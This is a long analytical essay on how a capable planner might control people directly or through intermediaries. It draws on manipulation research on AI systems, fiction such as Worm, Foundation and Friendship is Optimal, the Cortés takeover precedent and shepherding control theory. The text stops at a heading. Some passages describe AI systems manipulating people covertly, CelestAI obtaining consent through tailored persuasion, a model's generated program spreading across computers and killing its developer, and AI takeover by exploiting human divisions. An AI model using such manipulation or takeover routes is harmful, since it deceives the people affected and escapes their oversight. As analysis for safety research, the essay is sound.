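# How a capable planner could control other agents, directly or through intermediaries

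## Direct control, indirect control and manipulation: the basic distinctions

An agent that wants something from another agent can act on it directly, or it can influence a third party whose conduct brings about the result. Political scientists treat both routes as forms of power, which Robert Dahl defined in 1957 as the ability to get people to do what they would otherwise not have done. Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics* that this definition covers physical force, coercion, manipulation and rational argument, though it matters a great deal which of them a government uses.

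AI researchers took up the question once software began to recommend, negotiate and write for large numbers of people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to expect such systems to manipulate people even when no designer wants them to. A language model trained on human text can learn manipulative tactics from it. Manipulation may also earn a system more reward. For example, a video recommender rewarded for watch time might do best by getting a user to start a ten-part series, because people dislike abandoning what they have begun, whether or not they get anything out of it.

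### One vote and several ways to get it

Paul wants a committee to approve a proposal, and the result depends on one member, Tess. He can argue with her, threaten her, or get hold of her ballot and cast the vote himself. He can also get Ivan, a colleague whose judgement she trusts, to argue for him. Paul is the planner, the agent who chooses his actions by their expected effects, including their effects on other people. Tess is the target, the agent whose conduct he wants to change. Ivan is an intermediary, a third agent through whose conduct Paul influences her. Any of the three could be an AI system.

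Most people would call the route through Ivan indirect. Some would also call arguing with Tess indirect, compared with grabbing the ballot, because Paul then has to influence what Tess thinks. "Indirect" can therefore refer to either of two independent distinctions: whether Paul changes Tess's decision or makes it irrelevant, and whether he acts himself or through somebody else.

| | Paul does it himself (direct control) | A third party does it (indirect control) |
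|---|---|---|
| Tess still decides (influence) | Paul argues with Tess, or threatens her | Ivan, at Paul's prompting, argues with Tess |
| Tess's decision no longer counts (override) | Paul fills in Tess's ballot | Paul talks the committee's clerk into recording Tess as a yes |

A safeguard that works in one cell may not work in another. A lock on the ballot box stops Paul from forging a vote but not from arguing. Even if Tess learns to distrust everything Paul tells her, Ivan can still influence her. The clerk's cell also involves influence, but on the clerk rather than on Tess, who might never find out that there was anything to resist.

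Noggle discusses a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow in which the cells combine. Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to take him. Half an hour later he returns with policemen, who have talked him down and suggest a night's observation. The clinic admits him. The policemen are intermediaries, and Smith got them to act by making them believe he was a suicide risk. He changed the situation of the officer, who is the target, but not the officer's beliefs about his motives, since he had told him the plan. The officer still decides, but he has no workable alternative to admitting Smith.

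Other tactics change the outcome without changing anybody's decision. Noggle's examples include gerrymandering and a case of William Riker's, in which the chairperson of an aviation club arranged a series of votes on which planes to lease. Suppose three members rank planes A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. If the chair puts B against C first, B wins two to one, and then A beats B two to one. If he starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C, and if he starts with A against C, C wins and then loses to B. The chair can get whichever plane he likes while every member votes honestly, so this case belongs in the bottom row of the table. Riker argued that the chair did nothing wrong, since no neutral agenda was available. Noggle finds that defence less compelling for electoral districts, because only some ways of drawing the lines shut voters out.

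### Persuasion, deception and coercion

One kind of influence, in the sense of the table's top row, is persuasion, which works by arguments or framing. Framing is hard to classify because it can move people without telling them anything new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mentions some evidence that patients choose an operation more readily when told of a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate. Both figures are true and equivalent, and philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this effect is still just persuading.

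Deception works by creating false beliefs, which doesn't require false statements. Someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes, as Carroll and colleagues note. On most accounts, a deceiver must intend to produce a belief he thinks is false. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, drop that requirement and adapt a definition from the study of animal signals. Under their definition, deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal and responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is false. They add that withholding a signal can also count, since people expect an AI system to cooperate with them. This definition includes white lies, since it doesn't matter whether the receiver benefits, but it treats a false statement that doesn't benefit the sender as only an error.

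Coercion works by threatening or imposing costs. Carroll and colleagues adopt the philosopher Allen Wood's account, in which the coercer leaves the target only one acceptable option. Coercion in this sense leaves Tess's ability to decide intact and depends on it, because she has to see that giving in is now her best option. Accounts differ on whether plain physical force also counts. Kiener's encyclopedia entry, *Coercion*, includes both force and threats. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) describes a tradition going back to Robert Nozick that identifies coercion with using threats to pressure another's will. The table sorts methods by their effect on the decision. A threat is in the top row because Tess could still defy it, and a locked door is in the bottom row because it works whatever she decides.

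The legal study *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) sorts influence by whether the planner changes the target's options or her understanding of them, and by whether she still has acceptable alternatives afterwards. Good arguments change Tess's understanding and leave her alternatives open. A bribe changes her options, but she can turn it down and be no worse off than before. A serious threat changes her options and leaves her no acceptable alternative.

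### Manipulation: four axes and two definitions

Writers on manipulation usually distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion. They agree on little else, and they disagree about whether it can be defined precisely enough for further work to build on. Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions and found that they differ along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

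A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises the reward, or lowers the loss, that the system receives in training. Causal influence diagrams, covered later, make this definition precise. A system can have this incentive and never act on it. A partly trained system may not have found the strategy yet, and a system whose outputs barely affect people may gain nothing by trying.

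Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They say this implies nothing about minds or moral status. One test they consider is Hal Ashton's, which he modelled on criminal law. Under this test, an agent intends a result if it had other actions available, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Paul meets all four conditions, since he could have left Ivan alone, will hear how the vote went, expects Ivan's arguments to sway Tess, and wants a yes vote. The last two conditions are harder to check for an AI system because they depend on what the system predicts and what it is optimising for.

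Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of the specific ways in which a system is trying to change her. The word "specific" matters for indirect control because Tess may know that Paul wants her vote without knowing that he is behind what Ivan tells her over lunch. An intermediary can therefore make an influence covert even if nobody says anything false. Covertness is also hard to measure. Researchers can ask people whether a system influenced them, but people misjudge how such systems work, and the question itself encourages them to say yes.

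Harm seems to be the most important axis, but it is also the hardest to apply. The usual approach compares how a person fares with how she would have fared had the system not acted, so someone has to specify that baseline. Her state at the start is a poor choice, because people change anyway and many changes are good for them. Researchers have tried to estimate how people's preferences would drift "naturally", without a recommender. But the natural drift might be towards polarisation, and "without a recommender" could mean random posts, posts in order of time, a competitor's product or no platform at all, and choosing any of these involves a value judgement.

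Carroll and colleagues leave harm out of their definition of manipulation. They propose that a system manipulates if it behaves as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person or another agent, and does this intentionally and covertly. They accept that some well-meant nudges therefore count as manipulation. The "as though" covers systems with no incentive at all. For example, an untrained recommender with random settings has no objective, yet it could by chance shift its users' beliefs covertly and consistently.

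The phrase is also too broad, as they acknowledge. For any behaviour x, there is an objective f that rewards exactly that behaviour, with f(x) = 1 and f(y) = 0 for every other y. Every system that influences anyone would then be acting as though it had an incentive to. One remedy they suggest is to count only objectives that describe the behaviour compactly. Suppose a recommender is just a lookup table, a fixed list of responses. If it covertly influences everyone it meets, across many settings, "keep people engaged" describes its behaviour in three words, and it counts as manipulative. If it covertly influences one person in one setting and acts randomly elsewhere, the objective would have to single out that setting and would be about as long as the list itself, so the recommender probably doesn't count. This seems a sensible repair, though the verdict then depends on which objectives the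 observer considers.

Kenton and colleagues had proposed a less demanding definition of manipulation two years earlier, for systems that act only through text. It requires that a human registers something from the system and responds in a way that benefits the system. She must respond because the system bypassed her rational deliberation, because she took on a faulty mental state, or because she faces a penalty from the system for not complying. The definition doesn't require intent, and it excludes accidents by requiring that the system benefit. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) defends a similar approach, using YouTube's recommender as an example. The recommender is designed to maximise engagement, so its influence on users is not accidental, even if nobody intended any particular effect.

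The two definitions classify Smith's water tower case differently. On the definition of Carroll and colleagues, Smith manipulated the policemen, because they didn't know his plan, but coerced the officer, who had heard the whole plan in advance and acted against his will. On the definition of Kenton and colleagues, applied to a human planner, Smith manipulated all of them, because the policemen acted on a false belief and the officer acted under pressure. Rudinow also concluded that Smith manipulated them all. Ordinary usage gives this broader view some support, since nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. But Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad, since it includes graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, and possibly jokes and plot twists.

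Indirect control also raises a problem for Kenton and colleagues' definition, which requires the human to register something from the system. Tess registers nothing from Paul because everything reaches her from Ivan, so the definition, read literally, covers what Paul did to Ivan but not what he did to Tess. Carroll and colleagues' definition has no such condition and allows for non-human intermediaries. It is therefore the better working definition here, although it excludes open pressure, which needs separate treatment as coercion.

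### What the intermediary knows

Paul can use Ivan in quite different ways, depending on how much Ivan knows. The comparison below follows from the structure of the case and uses no measurements.

Suppose Ivan knowingly takes part in the plan. Paul then has a skilled helper who can listen to Tess's objections, drop an argument that isn't persuading her and report back. But Paul has to trust Ivan, who can ask for something in return, lose his nerve or tell Tess everything. If anyone investigates, Ivan is also a witness to the whole scheme.

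Suppose instead that Paul lies to Ivan, for example about what the proposal will cost. Ivan now argues sincerely, which probably makes him more convincing. Paul no longer needs Ivan's loyalty, but he does need Ivan to keep believing the lie. Paul also has less precise control, because Ivan will make the case as he understands it and may stress the wrong thing or check the figures. Ivan can't reveal a plan he doesn't know about, but if he discovers the lie, he has both evidence and a grievance.

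The last possibility is that Ivan is merely predictable. Paul knows that Ivan talks about whatever he read that morning, so he circulates an accurate article that favours the proposal. He tells Ivan nothing false and asks him for nothing. This requires no trust and carries little risk of exposure, since each step looks innocent and Ivan has nothing to confess. Precision suffers most, because Paul has to predict two people without controlling either. If Ivan brings up the article 80% of the time, and Tess is persuaded 70% of the time when he does, the plan wins her vote through Ivan 56% of the time. Each further intermediary multiplies the probability by another such fraction. The loss of precision is smaller if the planner predicts better, or if the intermediary is software that the planner can test beforehand on a thousand versions of the message.

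Real intermediaries can act partly on false beliefs and partly as they normally would. Smith's policemen believed something false about him, but he also relied on them to respond as policemen normally do to a man on a water tower.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Claims about capable planners rest on stories, theorems, experiments and incidents. A story about a superior planner shows what its author assumes about how well the planner predicts people and how little they can do about it. The story can reveal an assumption that nobody had noticed they were making, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

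The aviation club example is a very small theorem. If the members hold those three rankings and vote honestly between pairs, the chair can always get the plane he wants. Algebra can't show how often real committees hold such rankings.

Experiments test the AI systems available at the time, so their results become outdated as those systems change. Carroll and colleagues sort studies of manipulation by whether the AI system is deployed or simulated, and by whether the people are real or simulated. Auditing a deployed system with its real users is the most realistic option, but it requires access that companies have little reason to grant. Researchers can use fake accounts instead, which avoids exposing people to manipulation, but a fake user reacts only as its programmer imagined a user would. Laboratory studies with volunteers raise their own ethical problems and tend to end before a slow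 effect could appear. Simulating both the system and the people is inexpensive but provides the least evidence about people. Studies with real people also face the baseline problem. Contact with almost any system changes people somewhat, and experimenters have to distinguish that change from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues see no obvious solution to this problem.

Incidents show what has happened in practice rather than in a model, and a single one is enough to refute the claim that something can't happen. But they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because the public record includes only cases that somebody noticed and chose to report. Covert influence through an unsuspecting intermediary is among the hardest kinds to notice.

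## Stories and thought experiments about control by a superior planner

Novelists and philosophers have imagined in some detail what it would be like to face a much better planner. Each story can be read as a model with its own assumptions about what the planner knows, how far ahead it sees, what channel it acts through and whether its victims can notice. The characters do find defences, but most of these depend on a single assumption in the story.

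### Contessa and the Simurgh

John McCrae, who writes as Wildbow, published the superhero web serial *Worm* between 2011 and 2013 and followed it with a sequel, *Ward*. Two characters in *Worm* use foreknowledge to plan, in nearly opposite ways.

Contessa works for a secret organisation called Cauldron. When she chooses a goal, her power shows her the steps that lead to it and lets her carry out each one perfectly. In one passage collected by the fan-run Worm Wiki, she steps into an aircraft that holds a prisoner, rewires a broken control panel, types in override codes and leaves with him. The narrator tries to have the aircraft call for help, but Contessa ends the call by pressing one button. She acts directly here, which corresponds to filling in the ballot herself in the Paul and Tess example.

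Contessa doesn't always work alone, though. As a girl she set out to kill an alien being, but just as she raised her knife, it stopped her from foreseeing its future. A woman who had come to help her struck the blow instead, following her directions. The same woman, later known as the Doctor, did the talking when the two offered people powers, because few would accept a strange drink from a child. In *Sundown* (2019), a chapter of *Ward*, characters who have freed Contessa from captivity discuss being her pawns, and one explains that her power is "all about the shortest path". A planner like this takes whichever route is shorter, direct or through other people, so a safeguard that blocks only the direct route would push it towards intermediaries.

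The power answers only the question she asks. One character in *Ward*, quoted on Worm Wiki, faults her for sending a messenger to distract an enemy, when she had other distractions available, without anticipating that this might get a friend killed. Certain people and creatures are also invisible to the power, so she has to rely on what she already knows about them, and she admits that this can go wrong. One is Eidolon, a hero who works with Cauldron. She knows him well enough to win an argument with him, but he knows how she operates and would see what she was doing, so she usually says nothing around him.

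The Simurgh, who looks like a giant winged woman, is one of the Endbringers, monsters that attack a city every few months. She can see the past and the future, and during an attack people hear her scream inside their heads. Most of them seem normal afterwards, but months or years later some do something disastrous. When she attacks Madison, Wisconsin, she pulls a group of teenagers through from a parallel Earth. One of them, Noelle, is badly hurt, and her friends give her half a vial of a power-granting liquid they found in the ruins. It slowly turns her into a monster. Well over a year later, in another city, Noelle produces hostile copies of the heroes who fight her, and the copies reveal secrets that discredit the country's leading hero organisation.

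The Simurgh is far away when this happens, and nobody can prove that she planned it. For most of the serial, nobody knows why the Endbringers kill people, according to TV Tropes, another fan site. The defenders therefore can't predict what a victim will do from the Simurgh's goals. They limit exposure instead, which might also serve as a design rule for AI systems. They count the minutes each person spends within range of the scream and pull people out before they reach the limit. In Madison, the authorities wall off the affected area with its inhabitants inside.

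An advantage of this policy is that nobody has to understand the plan. People do have to know the channel, so the policy would be useless if the scream were silent. It is also cruel, because it confines many people who might never have hurt anyone. A planner who can see the future can also foresee the quarantine, and Noelle's group does get past the cordon.

### Seldon and the Mule

In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, which began to appear in 1942, Hari Seldon uses a science called psychohistory to forecast how whole populations will behave, though it can't predict any individual. The forecasts work only if the population is very large and unaware of the analysis. Seldon foresees the fall of a galactic empire followed by thirty thousand years of barbarism, and he founds a colony on a remote planet to shorten that period to a thousand. He tells the settlers that their job is to write an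 encyclopedia. Fifty years later, in a recording, he tells their successors that the encyclopedia was a fraud and that their circumstances now leave them only one course of action.

Seldon works by arranging situations. Bel Riose, a gifted imperial general, sets out to conquer the colony. He has heard of Seldon's predictions and means to defy them, but he does not know how they will come true. The colony's agents try to stop him and achieve nothing, but the emperor recalls and arrests him anyway. A weak general would have posed no threat, and a strong emperor keeps his throne by not tolerating strong generals, so it hardly matters who holds either post. The emperor's suspicion produces the result Seldon planned, generations after Seldon's death.

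In Asimov's story, Seldon also left behind a secret group of psychologists, the Second Foundation, to correct deviations from his forecast. When the colony finds out about them, it stops behaving as the plan requires, because some people now rely on the hidden guardians and others want to destroy them. The group can't predict the colony again until it restores people's ignorance, so it sacrifices fifty of its members to make the colony believe it has wiped them all out.

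The Mule is a mutant who changes people's emotions directly. Psychohistory can't foresee him, since he is a single individual with an ability that nobody had before. He fills defenders with despair and turns enemies into devoted followers. One of these followers, Han Pritcher, remembers fighting the Mule and knows exactly what the Mule did to him, but doesn't mind because the Mule has removed his objection. He is an exception to the assumption, made in most accounts of manipulation, that a victim who learns the truth will object.

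The Mule's control takes away some of his converts' initiative. He eventually sends an unconverted man along on the search for the Second Foundation because Pritcher alone isn't finding it. He suffers his worst setback because he leaves one person's mind untouched. While he is travelling among his enemies disguised as a clown, Bayta Darell is kind to him, and he values her kindness so much that he doesn't control her. She is therefore able to notice that defeat follows the clown from planet to planet, and she shoots a scientist who is about to reveal where the Second Foundation is.

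### An AI that needs people to say yes

*Friendship is Optimal* is a 2012 novella by a writer called Iceman, set around an online game based on *My Little Pony*. A game studio builds an AI, CelestAI, and gives it the goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI concludes that the best way to do this is to scan people's brains and run them as ponies in a simulated world. Its creator has forbidden it to alter or upload anyone without consent, so it has to persuade people to agree.

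CelestAI talks to each player through the game, learns what that person cares about, and tailors an offer to it. As people accept, the world outside gets emptier and poorer, which makes the offer look better to those who remain. Almost everyone eventually accepts. CelestAI follows the consent rule throughout, but the rule does little to restrain it, because it requires people to agree without limiting what CelestAI may do to get their agreement. Each acceptance also changes the options of the people still outside, who never consented to that change.

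Iceman no longer stands by the story as a forecast. He thinks today's language models work nothing like CelestAI, because they learn human values from text and don't maximise a fixed goal as he had imagined. The point about consent depends only on the AI being far more persuasive than the people it talks to, not on how the AI works inside.

| Planner | What it knows | How far ahead | Channel | Can victims notice? |
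|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contessa | The steps to almost any goal, outside her blind spots | Decades | Her own actions, or other people where that is shorter | Those who know of her can be wary |
| The Simurgh | The past and future of people she reaches | Years | A scream, then the victims' own conduct | They hear it but can't tell what it changed |
| Seldon | How very large populations behave | A thousand years | The situation in which he places a colony | They know of a plan but not its content |
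| The Mule | The emotions of people near him | No further than a good general | Direct changes to emotion | Converts know and don't mind |
| CelestAI | Each person's values | Far beyond the end of human society | Conversation that leads to consent | They know who is talking to them |

Foresight matters less in Asimov's Foundation stories than one might expect. The Mule has no more foresight than an ordinary commander, yet he wrecks Seldon's thousand-year plan within a few years because he can change people in ways that Seldon's statistics don't cover.

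### Options that the target cannot imagine

In all of these stories, the reader can understand what the planner did once somebody explains it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer suggests that we shouldn't count on this. A human author can't give an example of an option that no human could think of, so Conitzer puts humans in the superior planner's place and ants in ours. He supposes that ants had somehow got humans to serve them, and writes short memoirs by the humans.

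In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near the ants' colonies, so they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop them next to the colonies and spear them. Occasionally an anteater eats a lot of ants first. The ants see danger followed by rescue. They couldn't have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards, because they can't grasp the concept. Conitzer contrasts this with the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, where people can at least regret not having foreseen it.

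Two of the other memoirs test limits on how the humans may influence the ants. In one, the humans may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, though an ant that knows where a predator is can't always avoid it. They can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants. In the next, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise, such as turning an infected ant away from the colony. They aren't allowed to develop an antifungal, and many colonies still collapse. The rule also doesn't clearly prevent abuse. Conitzer points out that the humans might steer ants towards an anteater for the satisfaction of killing the anteater at the last moment. The ants may not be able to tell this from being steered away from a fungus.

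The humans in these memoirs are doing what the ants somehow asked of them, so the argument is more about how hard it is to instruct a superior planner than about how a hostile one would behave. It also assumes an enormous gap in ability. Conitzer considers whether a superintelligent AI might be only somewhat beyond us, so that people could follow its reasoning with effort and help. He doubts this, noting that after a century physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics. He finds it more realistic that an AI might be vastly better than people in some respects, such as speed or engineering, but understand the world less well in others. People facing such a system would be better off than the ants, because they could ask it questions, check some of its answers and ask a second system about the rest.

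### A text-only system and the person who runs its output

People can do far more with text than the ants can do with what the humans tell them, especially if the text is a computer program. The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* centers on a story about this. A developer has made a language model with better intuition than any human who has ever lived, but without goals, memory or the ability to think for longer than about ten seconds at a time. The developer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program. The program would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run whatever came back.

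In the story itself, the developer reads the program, sees that it would execute unspecified code, and doesn't run it. The essay then describes what might have happened if the developer had run it. The program might have crashed, since errors in generated code tend to pile up. It might have placed many orders for paperclips. Or some of the copies of the model might have noticed that they were badly coordinated and written further programs to coordinate them. Those programs might then have spread across the developer's computers, improved themselves, and eventually killed the developer.

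The model in this story has no such goal. It produced the program because training had made it good at answering questions, and a program that tries many ideas is a good answer. The model hardly counts as a planner in the sense used here, since it has no aim of its own for the program to serve. The program comes closer, because it has a stated goal and tries things to reach it. *Optimality is the tiger* concludes that strong optimisation is the danger and that agents are an effective tool available to it. Searching such a model for a hidden motive would therefore miss the problem.

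The disastrous branch requires a long run of luck, but one can doubt it without rejecting the rest. It is hard to dispute the more modest point that a system that can only write text acts through its readers, so its effects depend on the developer's habits as much as on the model. The developer in the story reads code before running it. Many developers now let AI systems run the code the systems write, and some don't read it first. The essay also concedes that the developer would presumably have had a harder time refusing if the model had been an agent that wanted the program to run.

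### Agents that someone designed: Pereboom and Mele

Philosophers imagine a more idealized superior planner, whose predictions can't fail. They use it to ask whether people can be responsible for their actions if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists believe people can be responsible, provided they act on desires they endorse, respond to reasons and aren't under compulsion.

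Derk Pereboom attacks this view with a series of four cases, which he set out in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) and revised in 2014. In each case, a man called Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons and meets the compatibilist's conditions.

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to deliberate, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, and he decides to kill White.
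2. The neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, and this leads to the same decision. They don't intervene again.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum grew up normally, in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that nothing relevant to responsibility changes from one case to the next. If so, Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world. He thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined what he did.

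In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the planner intervenes only once. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. From her knowledge of the complete state of the universe and all its laws, she works out that a particular zygote in a woman called Mary will grow into Ernie, a rational and self-controlled man who will decide after careful thought to do what brings about the event. She then assembles that zygote in Mary, atom by atom. The argument's first premise is that Ernie isn't responsible for what he does, because of how his zygote came about. The second is that his zygote doesn't differ, in any way that matters to responsibility, from an ordinary one in a deterministic universe. If both are true, determinism rules out responsibility. Mele doesn't endorse this conclusion and remains neutral on compatibilism.

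Compatibilists often reply that designing somebody in advance differs from controlling him as he goes along. Daniel Dennett's account of control in *Elbow Room* (1984) supports this reply. He holds that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. His example is a spacecraft sent to Mars. Radio signals take minutes to reach it, so engineers on Earth couldn't steer it through a landing and had to build a craft that would control itself. The neuroscientists in Pereboom's first case resemble someone holding a remote control, because they can press the button again if Plum wavers. In the second case they are more like the engineers after launch. A compatibilist can therefore excuse Plum in the first case and hold him responsible in the second, which stops Pereboom's argument at the second case.

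The counter-reply is that continuing control matters only to a planner who might be wrong. Engineers want a radio link because landings don't always go as they expect. Diana doesn't need one, since Ernie will never do anything she needs to correct. Acting once gives her everything the neuroscientists get by continuing to control Plum with a button, so it's hard to see why her distance from the deed should make Ernie more responsible. Pereboom adds that the verdict doesn't depend on there being a controller. He argues that Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that had formed by pure chance did to him what the neuroscientists do.

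John Martin Fischer agrees that Diana's role makes no difference, but he concludes that Ernie can be responsible, since ordinary people can be and Ernie is just like someone with an ordinary zygote. The dispute then depends on whether one is more confident that Ernie isn't responsible or that ordinary people can be, and further argument may not settle that.

We can hold Diana responsible for what Ernie, her intermediary, does without settling whether he is responsible too. The compatibilist's distinction also matters more when the planner is fallible. Unlike Diana, a real planner who designs an agent and then leaves it alone loses the chance to correct mistakes.

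### Cortés and his allies

Some examples come from history, where the planner could have failed. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about five hundred soldiers, and two years later he captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo used this and two similar conquests to argue that a small group with modest advantages can quickly gain control of a much larger society. On this view, an AI system wouldn't need an army or a miraculous technology if it could find and exploit existing quarrels.

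Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs is a good example of indirect control. The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, but most of the soldiers who besieged Tenochtitlan came from Tlaxcala and other peoples who were already enemies of the Aztecs or resented paying them tribute, so Cortés didn't have to create the hostility he used. To talk to these allies he relied on Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Nahuatl and Maya, so he needed one intermediary to reach all the others.

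The analogy has serious limits. The Tlaxcalans had aims of their own, and one could just as well describe them as planners who used a band of well-armed foreigners against an old enemy. Historians such as Matthew Restall have argued that the traditional story gives Cortés far too much credit, partly because so much of it comes from letters he wrote to justify himself to his king. Smallpox, which no Spaniard had planned, reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the emperor. The Aztecs had already driven Cortés out of the city that summer, inflicting heavy losses, and he survived because Tlaxcala took him in.

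People also remember Cortés because he won. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about three hundred men, of whom four survived. Any estimate of how often a small group of capable strangers takes over a large society has to include failures like his. The conquest of Mexico shows that such a takeover can happen when the locals are divided and the newcomers get lucky. We can't learn from this history whether an AI system's advantage over people would be larger than the Spaniards' advantage over the Aztecs.

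### What an author can stipulate

Narváez's men died because events didn't go as planned, but an author can make events fit a character's plan. A reader once asked Wildbow how fast Contessa's power reacts to unforeseen changes, and he answered, according to Worm Wiki, that "all changes are foreseen, as a rule". An author can also decide who wins when planners compete. When readers discussed what happens if Contessa and the Simurgh plan against each other, Wildbow agreed with one who said that each normally limits the futures available to the other, except that Contessa's power apparently wins. That result is a rule of the fiction, which no one could have derived by reasoning about prediction.

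Authors decide on the weaknesses too. Contessa can't see the Endbringers or Scion, the being who threatens to destroy humanity. There is an explanation for this in the serial, but the limit also keeps her from resolving the plot early. The Mule spares Bayta's mind because he is lonely, but Asimov also needed somebody to stop him. It would be wrong to infer from such stories that superior planners never fail or that they tend to have a convenient blind spot.

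One exchange in *Ward*, quoted on Worm Wiki, shows how much the stipulation can hide. The characters conclude that if Contessa fought a very strong opponent while ill and short of sleep, she might need fifty steps instead of the usual fifteen, but would still win every time. If instead each step worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, and a single failure ruined the plan, fifteen steps would succeed about 86% of the time and fifty steps about 61%. A real planner could improve these odds by watching for failed steps and replacing them, which is how control engineers deal with the limits of long-range prediction.

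## Control theory: steering a group through some of its members

Control engineers usually get a system to a goal by repeatedly measuring how far off it is and correcting it. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (di Bernardo, 2026) reviews ways to do this with large groups of agents, such as robot swarms. It calls control direct if the controller commands every agent, and indirect if it commands only a few, which then move the rest by interacting with them. Those few are intermediaries, as Ivan was when Paul used him to reach their colleague Tess, but unlike Ivan they always obey.

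Most of the agents in this work are points moving on a plane, far simpler than people. That simplicity allows definite mathematical answers to questions such as how many intermediaries a planner needs and how much precision it loses by working through them.

### The shepherding problem

In the shepherding problem, a controller determines how the herders move, and the targets move only randomly or in response to the herders. Researchers often simplified the problem by assuming that the targets flock together on their own and that every herder knows where all the other herders and targets are. Lama and di Bernardo dropped both assumptions in *Preliminary results on the herdability of complex multiagent systems via local information* (2023). The description below follows the simpler version of their model in *Shepherding control and herdability in complex multiagent systems* (2024).

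The targets start at random positions on a large disc, and the herders have to bring them into a central circle with a fifth of the disc's radius. A target with no herder nearby wanders at random and ignores the other targets. When a herder is less than 2.5 units away, the target also moves directly away from it, at a speed of three times the difference between 2.5 and the herder's distance. A herder 1.5 units away therefore makes the target retreat at speed 3. Targets retreat at a speed of at most 7.5, while herders can reach 8. The herders need this small advantage because they could otherwise end up chasing targets endlessly.

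A herder considers only targets within its sensing radius. If it sees another herder, it ignores any target that is closer to that herder than to itself. From the remaining targets, it picks the one farthest from the goal. It then heads for a point 1.25 units from that target, on the side away from the goal, so that the target retreats towards the goal. A herder that senses no target to chase returns to the goal region and waits there.

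The herders divide up the work without anyone coordinating them during the herding, because each applies the same rule to what it can see. The planner is the engineer who wrote the rule, and she doesn't need to be present once the herders have it.

Lama, di Bernardo and Klapp (2025), in *Nonreciprocal field theory for decision-making in multi-agent control systems*, tested how much herding depends on picking the right target and pushing from the right side by making each choice an adjustable setting. With both settings at zero, herders headed straight for the average position of the targets they saw, and the targets stayed spread out evenly. Either choice alone produced some containment, and both together worked best. They also tried other herder rules without changing how the targets responded. Depending on the rule, the herders drove the targets out of a region, arranged them in stationary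 stripes or sent them travelling in waves. So knowing exactly how a target responds to pressure isn't enough to tell what the planner wants.

### How many herders it takes

Lama and di Bernardo call a group of targets herdable by a given number of herders if those herders can bring nearly all the targets (99% in their main results) into the goal region in finite time. They ran 50 simulations for each combination of herder and target numbers to find the smallest number of herders that succeeded.

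If the herders could see everything, the number of herders needed grew only as the square root of the number of targets, so four times as many targets needed about twice as many herders. A rough explanation is that the targets spread over an area while the herders line up along its edge, and the length of the edge grows as the square root of the area.

When the herders had limited sight, the square-root rule still held for large groups, but below a certain number of targets the task required more herders. In the 2023 simulations, ten herders could do worse with fewer targets to collect.

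This happens because a herder with limited sight finds its way by moving from one target to the next. Suppose we draw a line between any two targets that are no farther apart than the sensing radius. If the lines connect all the targets into one network, a herder that finds one target can eventually find the outermost ones. If the targets form separate clusters, the herder can miss some clusters entirely. As randomly placed points become denser, they change rather suddenly from mostly separate clusters to mostly one network, which physicists call percolation. The number of targets at which this happens is proportional to (R/ξ)², where R is the radius of the starting area and ξ is the sensing radius. Doubling the sensing radius should therefore cut the threshold to a quarter. The 2023 simulations roughly agree, with the threshold falling from about 100 targets to about 25.

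Being spread out protects targets only from a planner that has to search for them. A planner that already knows where to find everyone is like the herders that could see every target, which had no such threshold.

These results come from simulations of points, and the theory behind them is still incomplete. Lama and di Bernardo derived an equation for herders on a line and used it to show that herders reliably surround all the targets only if no gap between targets exceeds the sensing radius. This supports the percolation argument but doesn't prove it for a plane. The robot experiment that di Bernardo describes used up to 100 agents, most of them virtual, and tested direct control rather than herding.

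### Targets that follow, hesitate or change

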